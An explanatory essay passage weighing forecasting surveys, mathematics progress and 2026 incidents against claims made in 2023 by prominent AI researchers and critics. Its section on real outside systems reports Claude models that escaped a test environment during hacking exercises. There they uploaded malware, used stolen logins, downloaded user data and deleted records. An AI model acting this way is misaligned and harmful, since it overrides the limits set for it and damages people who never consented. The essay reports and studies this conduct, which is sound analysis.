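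Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender did not change their priorities. In April 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies, including longtermism, that they linked to eugenics. In May 2025 Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, which treats predictions of doom and utopia as two forms of the same hype. Better AI could weaken Bender's factual claim that the systems are much less capable than their makers say, but it would not affect the objection that companies exploit workers and take people's data.

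None of these statements shows anyone changing sides. But all except Bengio's date from before 2026, so they cannot show how that year's events affected the people who made them.

### Advances in mathematics and longer tasks

AI has advanced faster in mathematics than forecasters expected. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

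The 2023 collaboration's list of cruxes included whether AI would solve a famous mathematical problem by 2030. The median sceptic thought this more likely than the median concerned participant did, but neither group expected it to change the risk of catastrophe much. The sceptics' median estimate of that risk was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's median estimate was slightly lower if AI solved one.

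Progress in mathematics is relevant to Mitchell's doubts about how soon machines would match human intelligence, although she could reply that a system can excel at mathematics and still lack common sense. It has little relevance to LeCun's view, because he already expected machines to surpass people and thought engineers would keep them under control.

AI can also complete longer tasks than before. METR measures the longest software tasks, in human expert time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Experts and superforecasters surveyed in spring 2026 predicted that AI would manage tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

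*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports the results of that survey. Panellists rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans a 10. Among those who had also answered nine months earlier, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical, moved further, halving the gap between the groups. One would expect this kind of narrowing in a dispute about facts.

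People who expect AI to have a larger impact can still expect that impact to be good. Almost 70% of the superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. The two groups in the 2023 collaboration had also agreed that powerful AI was coming but disagreed enormously about whether it would destroy humanity.

The panel's forecasts of AGI bear on Ng's claim that a six-month pause in 2023 would come far too early. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if that happened, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster's date was 2047. Both dates are less distant than the 50 years Ng imagined, but more than two decades after the letter. If AGI arrived this century, the experts gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Anyone who takes that possibility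 seriously has less reason to wait.

### AI models in real outside systems

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told to find a hidden piece of information in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

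Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did. Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number, found a free email service when that failed, and uploaded malicious software to a public library of computer code. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.

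These incidents bear on several claims from 2023:

- LeCun expected developers to test systems in isolation before trusting them, and Ng saw no realistic risk of AI escaping. Isolation failed in these tests. The models did not copy themselves elsewhere, though, so Ng's belief that governments could still shut down the servers remains untested.
- Mitchell pointed out that GPT-4 could not use the web without a person typing everything in. The 2026 models worked on the internet by themselves for hours.
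- Mitchell also argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand what people did not want. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- Bengio argued that a machine could become dangerous just by pursuing a goal. Anthropic found that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks, which supports a mild version of his argument. It found no sign of goals beyond those tasks or of attempts to escape oversight, and some models tried to stop the exercise. They showed none of the drive to keep running that he had warned about.

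The incidents do not meet the conditions of the collaboration's best crux either. Mythos 5 acquired some resources, but nobody showed that it could copy itself and avoid shutdown in the wild. A sceptic from 2023 could accept everything in Anthropic's account and still keep an estimate of 0.12%.

People can also change their minds about a fact by studying the same events more closely. In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. By September its researchers had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that let them continue, and called the behaviour misaligned.

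LeCun could still cite later results as evidence that engineering can make AI safer. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Tegmark could answer that 30% is far from safe and that Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the problem. Anthropic itself cited the difficulty of such testing as a reason to support pacing the development of advanced AI.

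Gebru and Bender could object to the incidents without accepting any forecast about extinction, because a company's experiment had damaged other people's systems without their consent. That is a present harm and a question of accountability.
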